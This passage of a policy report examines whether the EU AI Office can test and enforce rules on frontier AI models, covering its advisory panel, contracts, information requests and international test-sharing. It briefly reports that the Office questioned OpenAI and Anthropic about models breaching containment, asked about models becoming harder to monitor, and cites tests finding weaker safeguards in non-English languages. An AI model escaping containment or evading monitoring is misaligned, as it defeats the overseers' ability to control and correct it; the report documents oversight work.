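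The panel can't easily act on its own. A formal alert about a dangerous model needs the votes of at least 31 members. A request for the Office to obtain information from a provider needs the support of 20, and the Office can refuse it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members are paid only for particular roles in tasks the Office has asked for, so an alert they prepare on their own initiative seems to be unpaid work. These limits protect companies from careless accusations but make the panel a poor substitute for staff who can start testing immediately.

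The panel has also been slow to start. Applications closed in September 2025, nine months before the appointments. The members first met in person on 23 November 2026, when they were still discussing the scope of their work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Abate was on the panel's published list that month, so if the list was up to date, the Office's lead scientific adviser was also one of the independent experts advising it. The rules don't forbid this, since they require independence from AI providers but not from the Commission.

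The Office also buys technical help from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts worth about €9 million in total, roughly what the US centre gets in a year. Five covered particular risks, such as hacking and loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. The shortage of qualified evaluators may be a tighter limit than money. According to Lawfare, there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models than there are staff in the Office's own unit.

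### Questions, but no published tests

Before its enforcement powers began, the Office spent a year in technical discussions with providers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, described this approach as very cooperative. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked extra questions of providers whose models could pose risks across the EU.

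The Hugging Face break-in had already embarrassed the EU. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Voss later said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying of the AI Act on 11 September, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore." He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On staffing, Virkkunen had told Parliament that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the AI Office's parent department.

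In the autumn the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The panel contributed some of the questions. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

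In an open letter, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power. Martino Lena makes the related criticism that providers still largely decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as choices. An Office with more testers could challenge such choices by running its own tests for longer.

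By early December the Office had announced no fines, recalls or orders to change a model, though it may have tested models privately. The Act partly explains why the Office would request information before evaluating a model, because one of the two grounds for an evaluation is that the provider supplied insufficient information.

### Sharing tests between countries

Japan and Singapore have taken a cheaper route than Britain. Japan opened its institute in 2024 inside an existing government technology agency, and Singapore made a university research centre its institute. Both belong to the group founded that year as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in which the AI Office represents the Commission, according to the OECD.

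In a joint exercise led by Singapore and published in 2025, the network's members tested the same models in ten languages, and speakers of each language checked the results. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. No single institute could easily have run this test, since few employ people who can judge a harmful answer in both Telugu and Swahili. A later exercise applied the same approach to AI agents.

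A small country can gain a lot from sharing tests. If ten institutes each build one difficult test and share it, each has ten for little more than the cost of one. A country with five specialists could concentrate on its own language or on one risk it knows well, and use other countries' tests for the rest. It would still need someone who understands the borrowed tests, because it would also inherit their errors, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy.

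Pooling tests works best for models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2. It doesn't give a small country access to unreleased models, which companies mostly offer to governments whose goodwill they need. Sharing a test among many governments also makes it more likely to leak and end up in a model's training data.

EU members can also pool effort by having their national authorities ask the scientific panel for help. This should be useful to countries like Malta and Cyprus, which could hardly staff an institute of their own. But by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 members had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcing the Act, as Yicai reported from a parliamentary briefing.

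### Has legal power made up for fewer staff?

The Office's legal powers probably make up for its small staff to some extent when it needs information from companies. The UK institute can ask OpenAI for a full account of its containment failures, but the Office can fine a company that gives a false or incomplete one. A few dozen people can send such requests to every major provider.

There is no sign yet that the European AI Office has the technical capacity to test frontier AI systems. The UK institute, which has no legal powers, has published its Zero Energy results and its investigation of Mythos 5. The Office could legally demand the records of a similar incident, but it hasn't shown that it could analyse them as thoroughly. Four months is a short time on which to judge the Office, though it had two years to prepare.

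The Commission could widen the Office's recruitment without new legislation. EU staff rules allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement, and the panel's membership shows that the Commission will trust foreign experts with this work. Using those exceptions for some of the 2027 posts would let the Office recruit from the much larger pool that the UK institute already hires from.
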